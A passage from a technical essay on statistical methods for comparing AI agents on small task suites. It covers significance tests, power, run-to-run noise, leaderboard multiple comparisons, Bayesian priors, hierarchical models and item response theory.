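They are also not evidence that the checkpoints were equally good. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per checkpoint would have a power of only 12%. Reaching the usual 80% would take 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint.

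Other evidence also suggests an improvement. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never completed. If the earlier checkpoint also made ten attempts, p is 0.21 for that simulation alone, and an exact test that combines both simulations, comparing the checkpoints only within each one, gives about 0.07. The research group Epoch AI calls the newer version "much stronger". A real improvement seems likely, but the results of 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 on the first simulation would not be enough to establish it on their own, and they leave its size very uncertain.

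Counting steps could give a more sensitive comparison, because it distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18. The difference between complete and failed attempts alone gives the overall average a standard error of at least 2.2 steps. If the newer checkpoint's four failures also averaged 18, its overall average would be 26, and the four-step gap could easily be due to chance. If they averaged 25, the overall average would be 29, and the gap might well be significant.

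AISI shows the newer checkpoint's steps only as a line on a chart, with a band from the worst attempt to the best. This band is not a confidence interval, and readers cannot calculate a standard error from it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) analysed five attempts by this checkpoint and found that its average levelled off at a high but not maximal number of steps. That is consistent with an improvement but isn't enough to test for one. Counting each step as a separate result would not help, because the steps in an attempt build on each other, so ten attempts give only ten independent results. The list of steps completed in each of the 20 attempts would be enough for a proper comparison.

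Small gaps between rival models deserve even less attention. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for the first Mythos checkpoint. Fisher's exact test gives p = 1 for this difference. AISI's later post reports that GPT-5.5 also had 3 successes in 10.

Each of these p-values except the combined one comes from a single environment, so even a significant one would not show that the newer checkpoint is better on company networks in general.

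Ten or twelve attempts are enough to detect a large difference between agents. In the December test, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts, just two failures by Sol would give a p-value of 0.011.

### Two agents on the same tasks

Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of results are independent, which is reasonable for separate attempts in one environment. When two agents are tested on the same suite, their results are not independent, because both tend to fail the hard tasks. A paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty by comparing the agents task by task.

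McNemar's test is the usual choice when each agent attempts each task once. It uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved, because tasks that both solved or both failed favour neither. If the agents were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that solved any such task.

Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 50, with 14 tasks solved only by A and 4 solved only by B. A fair coin tossed 18 times splits 14–4 or more unevenly about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), so the difference is statistically significant. But the same totals could come from 30 tasks that only A solved and 20 that only B solved, and then p would be about 0.20. Readers can't distinguish these cases if they only have the overall percentages, which is a strong argument for publishing the result of every task.

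Pairing is less useful for very small suites. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if one agent solves at least six tasks that the other fails, even if the other solves none that the first fails. The developer whose agent solved 9 of 10 tasks could therefore show that it was better than a rival only if the rival solved 3 or fewer. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, has the same limit.

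If two agents each make several attempts at every task, the tester can take the difference between their averages on each task and calculate a standard error from those differences, using the same method as for a single agent's task averages. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons with one result per agent and question. When there were few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true difference too rarely. The stated confidence level of an interval based on this standard error is therefore unreliable with only ten or fifteen tasks.

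### How many runs it takes to detect a small improvement

Even suites with hundreds of tasks give noisy results when each agent attempts each task only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. They tested three open models, each with two harnesses and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They ran each of the 12 combinations on the whole suite ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

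The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed between runs. A developer who happened to get the lowest score before an update and the highest after it could have reported a five-point improvement even if the update had no effect.

The gap between the highest and lowest results tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

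Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero did not remove the noise. In theory a model then always picks its most likely next token, but rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one pair of these runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

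To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard power formula. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true improvement, each agent needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

runs of the whole suite, where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs. A ten-point improvement needs only one run by this formula, so single runs are adequate for large differences.

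Success rates are much noisier on small suites. If attempts vary as much within tasks as they did here, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes about 10.6 points on ten tasks. Detecting even a ten-point improvement would then require each agent to run all ten tasks 18 times.

The formula also supports narrower conclusions than Bjarnason and colleagues suggest when they apply it to progress in the field. It doesn't account for luck in the choice of tasks, so nine runs can show that one agent is two points better on these 500 issues, but not necessarily that it is better at fixing software in general.

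### Leaderboards and many comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has up to a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents. A leaderboard of 26 agents has 325 pairs to compare, so even if all the agents were equally good, about 16 pairs would appear to differ.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 325 pairs, each p-value would have to be below 0.00015. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%, but it also misses many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead aims to keep false differences to 5% of those declared, on average. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/325, the second with 0.05 × 2/325 and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and declares the differences for that pair and all pairs ranked before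 it to be real.

A reanalysis of the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, applied this procedure to all 325 pairs of agents. It resampled whole tasks to account for the repeated attempts, at least five per task. About 23% of the pairs did not differ significantly, and neither did 24 of the 25 pairs of agents adjacent in the ranking. The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth all scored between 62% and 67%. Treating the 52,104 attempts as independent would have halved the width of the intervals and made many of these differences appear significant.

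The leaderboard can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but it can't reliably show which of two neighbouring agents is better. The reanalysis calls the 23% of pairs "statistically equivalent", which overstates the result. A test that finds no difference may lack the power to detect one. To show that two agents are equivalent, a tester has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, say two points either way, and then find that the whole interval for the difference lies within those limits. With 89 tasks, the interval is rarely narrow enough for this.

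Scores for the same model with different harnesses often differed by more than the scores of neighbouring agents on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 appears with four harnesses, and its scores span 15 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears with two, and its scores are 22 points apart. These were separate submissions and may have differed in other ways, but someone choosing between two agents a few places apart may gain more from trying another harness than from working out which agent really ranks higher.

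## Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A customer who reads that an agent solved 9 of 10 tasks may want to know the probability that its true success rate is above 70%. A 95% confidence interval can't answer this, because the 95% is how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true rate. A Bayesian analysis can, but someone must first choose a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. With only ten tasks, the choice of prior can change the answer from 89% to 8%.

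### Adding counts to a prior

Suppose again that the tasks are a random sample of long software jobs and that the agent attempted each once. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each true success rate θ after the test is proportional to its plausibility before the test times the probability of the observed results at that rate. For s successes and f failures, the probability of the results is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ.

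Analysts usually take the prior from the Beta family, because its formula has the same shape. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so the multiplication gives

θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹

Updating a Beta(a, b) prior with s successes and f failures gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + f), called the posterior. Its mean is (a + s)/(a + b + s + f), so a and b work like successes and failures from an earlier test.

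The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible. After 9 successes and 1 failure, the posterior is Beta(10, 2). It peaks at 90%, but its mean is 10/12, or 83%, because rates well below 90% fit the result better than rates well above it. Removing 2.5% of the posterior probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 59% to 98%.

Wilson's confidence interval for the same result is almost identical, at 60% to 98%, but a confidence interval alone doesn't justify assigning probabilities to this agent's true rate. Someone who accepts the model and the uniform prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 59% and 98%. On the same assumptions, the probability that the rate is above 70% is 89%, and the probability that it is above 90% is only 30%.

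The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one agent is better than another, which Bowyer and colleagues count among its main benefits. The older checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. With a separate uniform prior for each success rate, the posteriors are Beta(4, 8) and Beta(7, 5), and there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate. Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.37 for the same results, but that value is calculated assuming the two rates are equal. The 90% depends on a prior that treats the rates as independent and gives zero probability to their being exactly equal. An analyst who expected two versions of one model to perform similarly would use a prior in which the rates are correlated, and would estimate a smaller difference.

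### How much the prior matters with ten tasks

A common alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). It puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and leads to the same conclusions whether the analyst works with success rates or with odds. A sceptic might prefer a prior based on earlier results. For example, if the developer's previous agent solved 2 of 10 similar tasks, the sceptic could use the 2 successes and 8 failures as the prior, Beta(2, 8).

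| Prior | Posterior after 9 of 10 | Mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the true rate is above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(10, 2) | 83% | 58.7% to 97.7% | 89% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(9.5, 1.5) | 86% | 61.9% to 98.9% | 93% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | Beta(11, 9) | 55% | 33.5% to 75.6% | 8% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors hardly differ in practice. The sceptical prior carries as much weight as the test because both consist of ten results, so it gives a posterior mean of 55%, halfway between the old agent's 20% and the new one's 90%. More tasks would reduce its influence. If the new agent had solved 90 of 100 different tasks, the posterior means would be 89% with the uniform prior, 90% with the Jeffreys prior and 84% with the sceptical prior.

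### Can the analyst choose the answer?

A customer who wants to reject the agent can pick the sceptical prior, while a developer who wants to sell it can pick the uniform one. Calling the uniform prior neutral doesn't fully answer this objection, because that prior treats every score from 0 to 10 as equally likely before the test, which few people would believe about a suite they knew anything about. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is often unreasonable, and that stating a prior openly at least lets others criticise it.

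Publishing the counts is the best protection against a prior that readers disagree with. If they know that the agent had 9 successes and 1 failure, they can add any a and b to those counts to get a new posterior. This is hard to do from the developer's interval alone, because they would first have to undo its prior.

Analysts can also show the result under several priors. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested its main Bayesian claims under priors of four widths, the widest ten times the narrowest. If a decision changes between reasonable priors, as it would here for a customer who requires 70%, ten tasks do not provide enough evidence to make it.

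An informative prior needs a stronger defence, and the best defence is to name the data behind it. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide for language-processing research, tells authors to state their priors clearly and, in most cases, to justify them. For Beta(2, 8), that means saying which agent produced the two successes, on which tasks and in how many attempts, and justifying the weight given to those results. Counting the old agent's results at full weight assumes that the new agent is no better, when the test was run to find out whether it is. If the sceptic counted each old result as a fifth of a new one, the prior would be Beta(0.4, 1.6) and the posterior mean would rise from 55% to 78%.

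Beta(2, 8) fits this case badly, because under that prior an agent would solve nine or more of ten tasks in only about one test in a thousand. A result that surprising means that either the new agent is very different from the old one or the two tests were not alike, for example because the developer allowed retries. Averaging the two sets of results hides the conflict between them.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of giving old results too much weight. They created eight artificial models, altered each slightly, and ranked the altered versions with and without priors based on the originals' results. Priors from a few trials of the originals improved the ranking when the altered versions had few trials. A prior from 16 trials also helped at first, but as new trials accumulated, it made the ranking less accurate than using no earlier data.

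Evaluators can instead use earlier data to estimate how much a success on each question indicates about a model's ability. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the success rates to place other models between them. They kept a uniform prior for the new model's ability, so the earlier data mostly described the questions. With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With ten or fewer, even the most likely position had a probability below 50%, so good earlier data did not make up for a very short test.

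For a result like 9 of 10, it seems best to report the interval from the uniform prior first, with the interval from any informative prior beside it. Bowyer and colleagues tested the uniform prior when it was wrong because the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. On small tests, its credible intervals were too wide, which is a fairly harmless error. They did not test wrong informative priors, which can produce narrow intervals in the wrong place.

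### A model for repeated attempts

Beta(10, 2) assumes one attempt per task. Pooling the developer's full table, with 90 successes in 100 attempts at ten tasks, would give an interval of 83% to 94%, which is too narrow for a claim about other tasks. A hierarchical model avoids this by describing the tasks and the attempts separately. The version Bowyer and colleagues use has three levels:

1. Each task has its own success rate p. The number of successes in N attempts at that task follows the binomial model with probability p.
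2. The task rates come from a shared distribution, Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). Its mean θ is the task-population rate, which is the quantity of interest. The number d controls how similar the tasks are. If d is large, every p is close to θ, and if d is near zero, the agent almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost always fails at the rest.
3. Both θ and d need priors. The prior for θ is uniform. The prior for d is Gamma(1, 1), an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

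In this model the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so a prior on d is also a prior on that correlation. A Gamma(1, 1) prior on d gives the correlation a median of 0.59 and a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.98. This prior suits agents fairly well, since Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77.

Fitting the model takes about a dozen lines of code. The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors and calculates the probability of the observed table given each pair. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to those probabilities, and the middle 95% of the resampled values of θ is the credible interval.

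For the developer's table, the posterior mean is about 86% and the interval runs from about 64% to 98%. With one attempt per task, the interval ran from 59% to 98%, so the other 90 attempts raised the lower limit by only about five points.

The single-attempt interval doesn't depend on d, because the chance of success in one attempt at a randomly drawn task is θ whatever the spread between tasks. The model therefore reduces to Beta(10, 2). The prior on d matters only when the agent attempts tasks more than once.

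Bowyer and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on artificial data with several questions per group, such as reading-comprehension questions about the same passage. Repeated attempts at the same task are grouped in the same way. The researchers compared the model with the bootstrap, with methods that ignore the groups, and with a normal-curve interval whose standard error accounts for the groups. Only the hierarchical model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. The group-adjusted normal interval had too little coverage on small data sets.

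This test favoured the hierarchical model because the artificial data came from the same model and priors that the analysis assumed, and 95% credible intervals then always have 95% coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions of θ, and with θ fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. Coverage stayed close to the stated level. But they always drew d from Gamma(1, 1), so they never tested the intervals with a wrong prior on the spread between tasks.

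### Ten tasks say little about the spread

The prior on the spread of task rates deserves that test, because a small suite provides little information to correct it. Suppose the task rates were normally distributed and a tester knew each of them exactly. The 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would then run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value with ten tasks, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. Real task rates are not normally distributed and testers only estimate them, so the uncertainty is usually greater.

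In the developer's table, the standard deviation of the ten task averages is 32 points, all of it due to the one task the agent failed. It would have been zero if the suite had left that task out, and 42 points if the agent had failed a second task as well. More attempts at the same ten tasks wouldn't make this estimate less dependent on which tasks are in the suite.

An analyst with few tasks should therefore vary the prior on the spread as well as the prior on the mean. Comparing the results with those from a second kind of model is another safeguard. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) repeated its Bayesian estimates of several sources of variation with a method that uses no priors and got similar values, so the priors had not produced the result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which had only five tasks, fitted models that treated each task separately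 and models that shared information across tasks, then chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. This check helps to choose between models but adds no information about untested tasks.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a Python package that fits hierarchical models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing software. An analyst can add levels beyond tasks and attempts, for example by grouping tasks into subjects, and can also compare several AI models or estimate the effect of a setting such as how long a model reasons. The package uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a group with few results towards the average of related groups.

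Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the hierarchical model on two data sets. One contained GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to two coding tests and two reasoning tests. Claude answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the model estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate for Claude was midway between the two, whereas a plain average over all its answers would be about 78%. The plain average gives every question equal weight, while the hierarchical estimate gives the two subjects equal weight. The two figures therefore mainly measure different things, although Luettgau and colleagues treat the plain average as an overestimate.

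The other data set is closer to agent testing. It has 11,650 attempts by four AI models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the AI models either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that drew a separate success rate from a Beta distribution for each combination of task, AI model and setting predicted the results better than one without that extra variation. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this statistical model for agent tests. They found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

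Luettgau and colleagues present HiBayES as suitable for fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. GAIA has few attempts per task, but its 165 tasks are enough to estimate the spread between tasks. Neither data set shows how the method performs with ten tasks.

The package's example priors could seriously distort estimates from a small suite. In the coding and reasoning analysis, the prior on the spread between subjects is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It implies a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subjects is below 0.2, or about five percentage points near a success rate of 50%. The two subjects differed by 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior in that analysis, but with ten answers per subject it would have pulled both estimates almost all the way to their common average. Anyone using the package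 on a small suite should replace these values.

### A separate prior for every task

Hariri and colleagues use a simpler model that treats each task separately. Each attempt falls into one of several categories, such as correct, partly correct or invalid, and each task has its own unknown probability for each category. The prior on those probabilities is a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Updating again means adding the observed counts to the prior's parameters, and a set of weights turns the categories into a score. The mean and standard deviation of the score have exact formulas, so they don't require simulation.

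With pass-or-fail scoring, a task with s successes in N attempts gets an estimated rate of (s + 1)/(N + 2). If a is the ordinary average accuracy, the average of these estimates over all tasks is

(1 + N × a)/(N + 2)

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate always rises when average accuracy rises. Hariri and colleagues prove that the two measures therefore rank agents in the same order if each agent has the same number of attempts per task. Their method adds a measure of uncertainty and a way to use partial credit, but with this prior it doesn't improve the ranking.

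The prior has a large effect when there are few attempts. For 9 successes in 10 tasks with one attempt each, the formula gives (1 + 0.9)/3, or 63%, compared with 83% from Beta(10, 2). The prior adds one invented success and one invented failure to each task, so it contributes 20 results and the test only 10. The 95% interval is about 49% to 78%, which excludes the observed 90%. Hariri and colleagues provide a conversion that centres the interval on the plain average instead, but with one attempt per task the interval is 90% plus or minus 44 points.

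Even with ten attempts per task, the developer's table gives an estimate of 83% and an interval of about 79% to 88%. When estimating the success rate on one task, a hierarchical model can use the other nine to infer that this agent's success rates tend to be close to 0% or 100%. A separate uniform prior for each task prevents this. The interval also describes only these ten tasks, because the formula doesn't account for which tasks the developer chose.

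Hariri and colleagues compared how quickly different measures settle on a stable ranking. In one experiment, 11 artificial models with known success probabilities each answered 30 questions up to 80 times. In another, 11 real models answered four sets of competition mathematics problems, and the reference was the ranking after 80 trials per question. On one set, the Bayesian ranking matched the reference and stayed matched after 27 trials on average, compared with about 49 for the best version of pass@k. On another set, the figures were 44 and about 70. On the AIME 2025 problems, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 trials.

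These results are good evidence that average accuracy needs fewer trials than pass@k to produce a stable ranking. They are much weaker evidence for the Bayesian method, since average accuracy would have performed identically. The reference ranking was also based on average accuracy, which disadvantages pass@k, which measures something else. A customer who can use the best of eight attempts may reasonably want a different ranking.

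Comparing models with similar success rates can also take many trials. Two of the artificial models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials on each of the 30 questions, the better one ranked higher in 84% of simulations, and it took about 199 trials to reach 95%.

### When credible intervals overlap

*Don't Pass@k* advises "do not declare a winner when intervals overlap". This rule is too strict, as it is for confidence intervals. If one agent solves 2 of 10 tasks and another solves 8 of 10, and the results are independent, the uniform-prior intervals are 6–52% and 48–94%. These overlap, so under this rule neither agent wins, even though the probability that the second agent has the higher true rate is 99.6%.

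Hariri and colleagues also use another rule for their rankings. They divide the gap by the standard deviation of the difference, √(σ₁² + σ₂²), to calculate the probability that the order is correct, and treat 95% as sufficient. When the two agents have equal standard deviations, this requires a gap of 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for the overlap rule. A gap of three standard deviations would therefore count as real under this rule but not under the overlap rule. This rule is the better one to use, although for small suites it is safer to draw samples from the two posteriors and count how often one agent is ahead than to assume the posteriors are normal.

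Neither rule makes the result apply to new tasks, since σ covers only the questions in the test.

Luettgau and colleagues use a riskier extension of the overlap rule, concluding that two models perform equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other. But an interval can contain another because it is based on little data. Suppose one agent solves 9 of 10 tasks and another solves 90 of 100 different ones. The second interval, 83% to 94%, lies inside the first, 59% to 98%, so by this rule the agents perform equally well. Yet there is a 32% probability that the first agent's true rate is below 80%. A Bayesian claim of equivalence should instead require a high posterior probability that the difference between the two success rates lies within a margin chosen in advance.

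## Models that allow for tasks of unequal difficulty

An agent that solves 9 of 10 easy tasks has the same success rate as an agent that solves 9 of 10 hard ones, and none of the intervals described so far would distinguish them. Item response models account for this difference by giving each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. Exam boards have long used such models for tests including the American SAT. Using them here requires difficulty estimates from another source, because one agent's results on ten tasks aren't enough to determine the difficulties.

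### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model. It works with the log-odds of success, which are 0 when the probability p is 50%, about 2.2 when it is 90% and about −2.2 when it is 10%. If A is the agent's ability and D the task's difficulty, the model states that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = A − D

This scale is measured in logits. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set it at the average difficulty of some large collection of software tasks.

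Suppose that all ten of the developer's tasks are easy, with a difficulty of −2. An agent that solves 9 of them has odds of success of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.2, so its estimated ability is 2.2 − 2, or about 0.2. If the ten tasks had a difficulty of +2, the same score would imply an ability of about 4.2. On a new task of difficulty 2, the model predicts a 14% chance of success for an agent with an ability of 0.2 and a 90% chance for one with an ability of 4.2.

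These estimates are rough. The standard error of an ability is 1/√(sum of p(1 − p) over the attempts), which here is 1/√(10 × 0.09), or 1.05 logits. The 95% interval for the agent from the easy suite runs from −1.9 to 2.3, so its success rate on the task of difficulty 2 could be anywhere from 2% to 57%. The standard error would fall to 0.63, the lowest possible with ten attempts, if the agent had an even chance of success on each task, and would rise to 3.2 if it had a 99% chance on each.

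A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability, because ten successes in ten become more probable as ability rises. The data still give a lower limit of −1.2, the ability that corresponds to the Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 69% on the easy tasks, but a point estimate requires a prior. With a normal prior centred on zero, the most plausible ability is 1.9 if the prior's standard deviation is 3, and 0.7 if it is 1. Changing the standard deviation from 3 to 1 therefore lowers the predicted success rate on a task of difficulty 2 from 46% to 21%, with the same data.

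If the tasks differ in difficulty, the estimated ability is the value at which the predicted success probabilities add up to the observed number of successes. With five tasks of difficulty −2 and five of difficulty +2, nine successes give an estimated ability of 3.4, whether the agent failed an easy task or a hard one.

### Discrimination, floors and ceilings

Some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model therefore gives each task a discrimination, c:

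ln(p/(1 − p)) = c(A − D)

When a task's discrimination c is large, the probability of success rises from near zero to near one over a narrow range of ability, and a success on that task counts for more in the ability estimate. An agent that solved nine of the ten easy tasks would have an estimated ability of −0.9 if all ten had a discrimination of 2, and 2.4 if all ten had a discrimination of 0.5.

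*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds two more parameters, a floor for tasks that an agent can pass by chance and a ceiling for tasks that even an excellent agent sometimes fails. All of these are plausible features of agent tests, but estimating each extra parameter requires results from many agents. A small suite usually provides too little data to fit anything more complex than the plain Rasch model.

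### What the model adds when every agent attempts every task

If agent i makes n attempts at task j, its number of successes follows the binomial model with success probability p, where ln(p/(1 − p)) = Aᵢ − Dⱼ.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to results from eleven agents that attempted each of 250 tasks four times. In each task, the agent has to find and repair security flaws that the researchers inserted into a real software project, without being told what or where they are. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 67%, and three other agents were within three percentage points.

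The fitted abilities necessarily rank the agents in the same order as their single-attempt success rates, because every agent made the same number of attempts at the same tasks. In the model, higher ability means more expected successes, so an agent with more successes gets a higher fitted ability. Anyone who only wants a ranking from a complete table doesn't need the model.

The model also estimates the agents' abilities relative to the difficulty of the tasks. On the task of median difficulty, it predicts success 77% of the time for the top four agents, 61% for the middle two and 42% for the bottom five, so adjacent groups are about 0.8 logits apart. It also estimates that 66 of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) are above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that agent has less than an even chance of success on each. Each difficulty estimate uses 44 attempts by eleven agents, so it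 is less noisy than one based on a single agent's four attempts.

The model is more useful when some agents haven't attempted every task. If one agent attempted mostly easy tasks and another mostly hard ones, their raw success rates aren't comparable, but their fitted abilities are, as long as the difficulty estimates are accurate.

### A suite is a choice of difficulties

The same two agents can have nearly equal or very different success rates, depending on how difficult the tasks are. For example, agents with abilities of 0.2 and 4.2 would score 98.5% and almost 100% on tasks of difficulty −4, but 14% and 90% on tasks of difficulty 2.

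Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They treat a score as the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged over whatever levels the suite happens to contain. They used Rasch models to estimate task difficulties in 25 benchmarks. In 10 of these, the tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. Sun and colleagues offer an even spread only as a default for testers with no particular use in mind. A customer should prefer the mix of difficulties in their own work.

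They also warn that a different mix of tasks can reverse a ranking. This can happen only if the agents' success curves cross, so that one agent is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. The curves never cross in the Rasch model, where the agent with the higher ability is more likely to succeed at every task. A reversal therefore suggests that one ability per agent isn't enough to describe their performance.

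Suppose an agent improves only on tasks within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest difficulty gap between neighbouring tasks in the suite. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no number of attempts at the existing tasks can reveal the improvement. The remedy is to write tasks that fall in the gaps. By adding three rewritten tasks to a benchmark, they reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

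### Difficulties from the results of other agents

One agent's results reveal only the difference between its ability and each task's difficulty. Adding 3 to the ability and to every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so we can't tell from the results whether the agent is good or the tasks are easy.

The most direct solution is to have other agents attempt the same tasks. The developer could run a few public agents on its ten tasks, or draw the ten from a benchmark with published results for each task. The estimated difficulties will still be uncertain. With 44 attempts per task, as in CWE-bench, each estimate has a standard error of at least about 0.3 logits. For the 20 tasks that no agent solved, the data give only a lower limit on difficulty.

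Duan and colleagues tested how well borrowed difficulties work. They took the results of between 14 and 70 agents on each of four versions of SWE-bench, chose an informative tenth of the tasks, and used a new agent's results on that tenth to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. The estimates were off by 4.1 percentage points on average, which was better than earlier item response methods. That is less impressive compared with random sampling, because the raw success rate on a random tenth of each benchmark would be off by at most 4.8 points, averaged over the four benchmarks. Even a tenth of the smallest benchmark is 30 tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluations with only ten tasks.

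### Difficulties predicted from the task itself

Predicting a task's difficulty by reading it would be much cheaper. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried this on four coding benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics*. They fitted a Rasch model to public results, then trained a regression to predict the fitted difficulties from each task's description, reference solution, tests and surrounding code. One set of inputs came from a language model that graded each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

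They evaluate the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column below uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including those the model is supposed to predict, so its values are upper bounds.

| What was new to the predictor | Average success rates only | Best prediction from task features | Fitted difficulties |
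|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The predictions clearly contain some information, and less of it for a benchmark that the predictor has never seen.

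Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show that the AUC overstates how well such predictors judge task difficulty, because it also depends on how well they distinguish strong agents from weak ones. In their data on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving every task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although this can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

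They therefore used the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within each benchmark, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Their best predictor reached 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks excluded from its training data. In a related run, it ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on benchmarks included in training and 60% on excluded ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

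Neither paper tests whether the ten tasks are easier than those in other suites, which is what the developer's customers most need to know. Krsteski and Meyer standardise difficulty within each benchmark, which removes any difference between benchmarks. The AUC for a single new benchmark can't detect such a difference either, because adding 3 to every predicted difficulty wouldn't change the order of the predictions. At present, predicting difficulty from text is a reasonable way to choose which draft tasks to try first, but it isn't good enough to convert a score of 9 out of 10 into an ability estimate.

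### Human working time as difficulty

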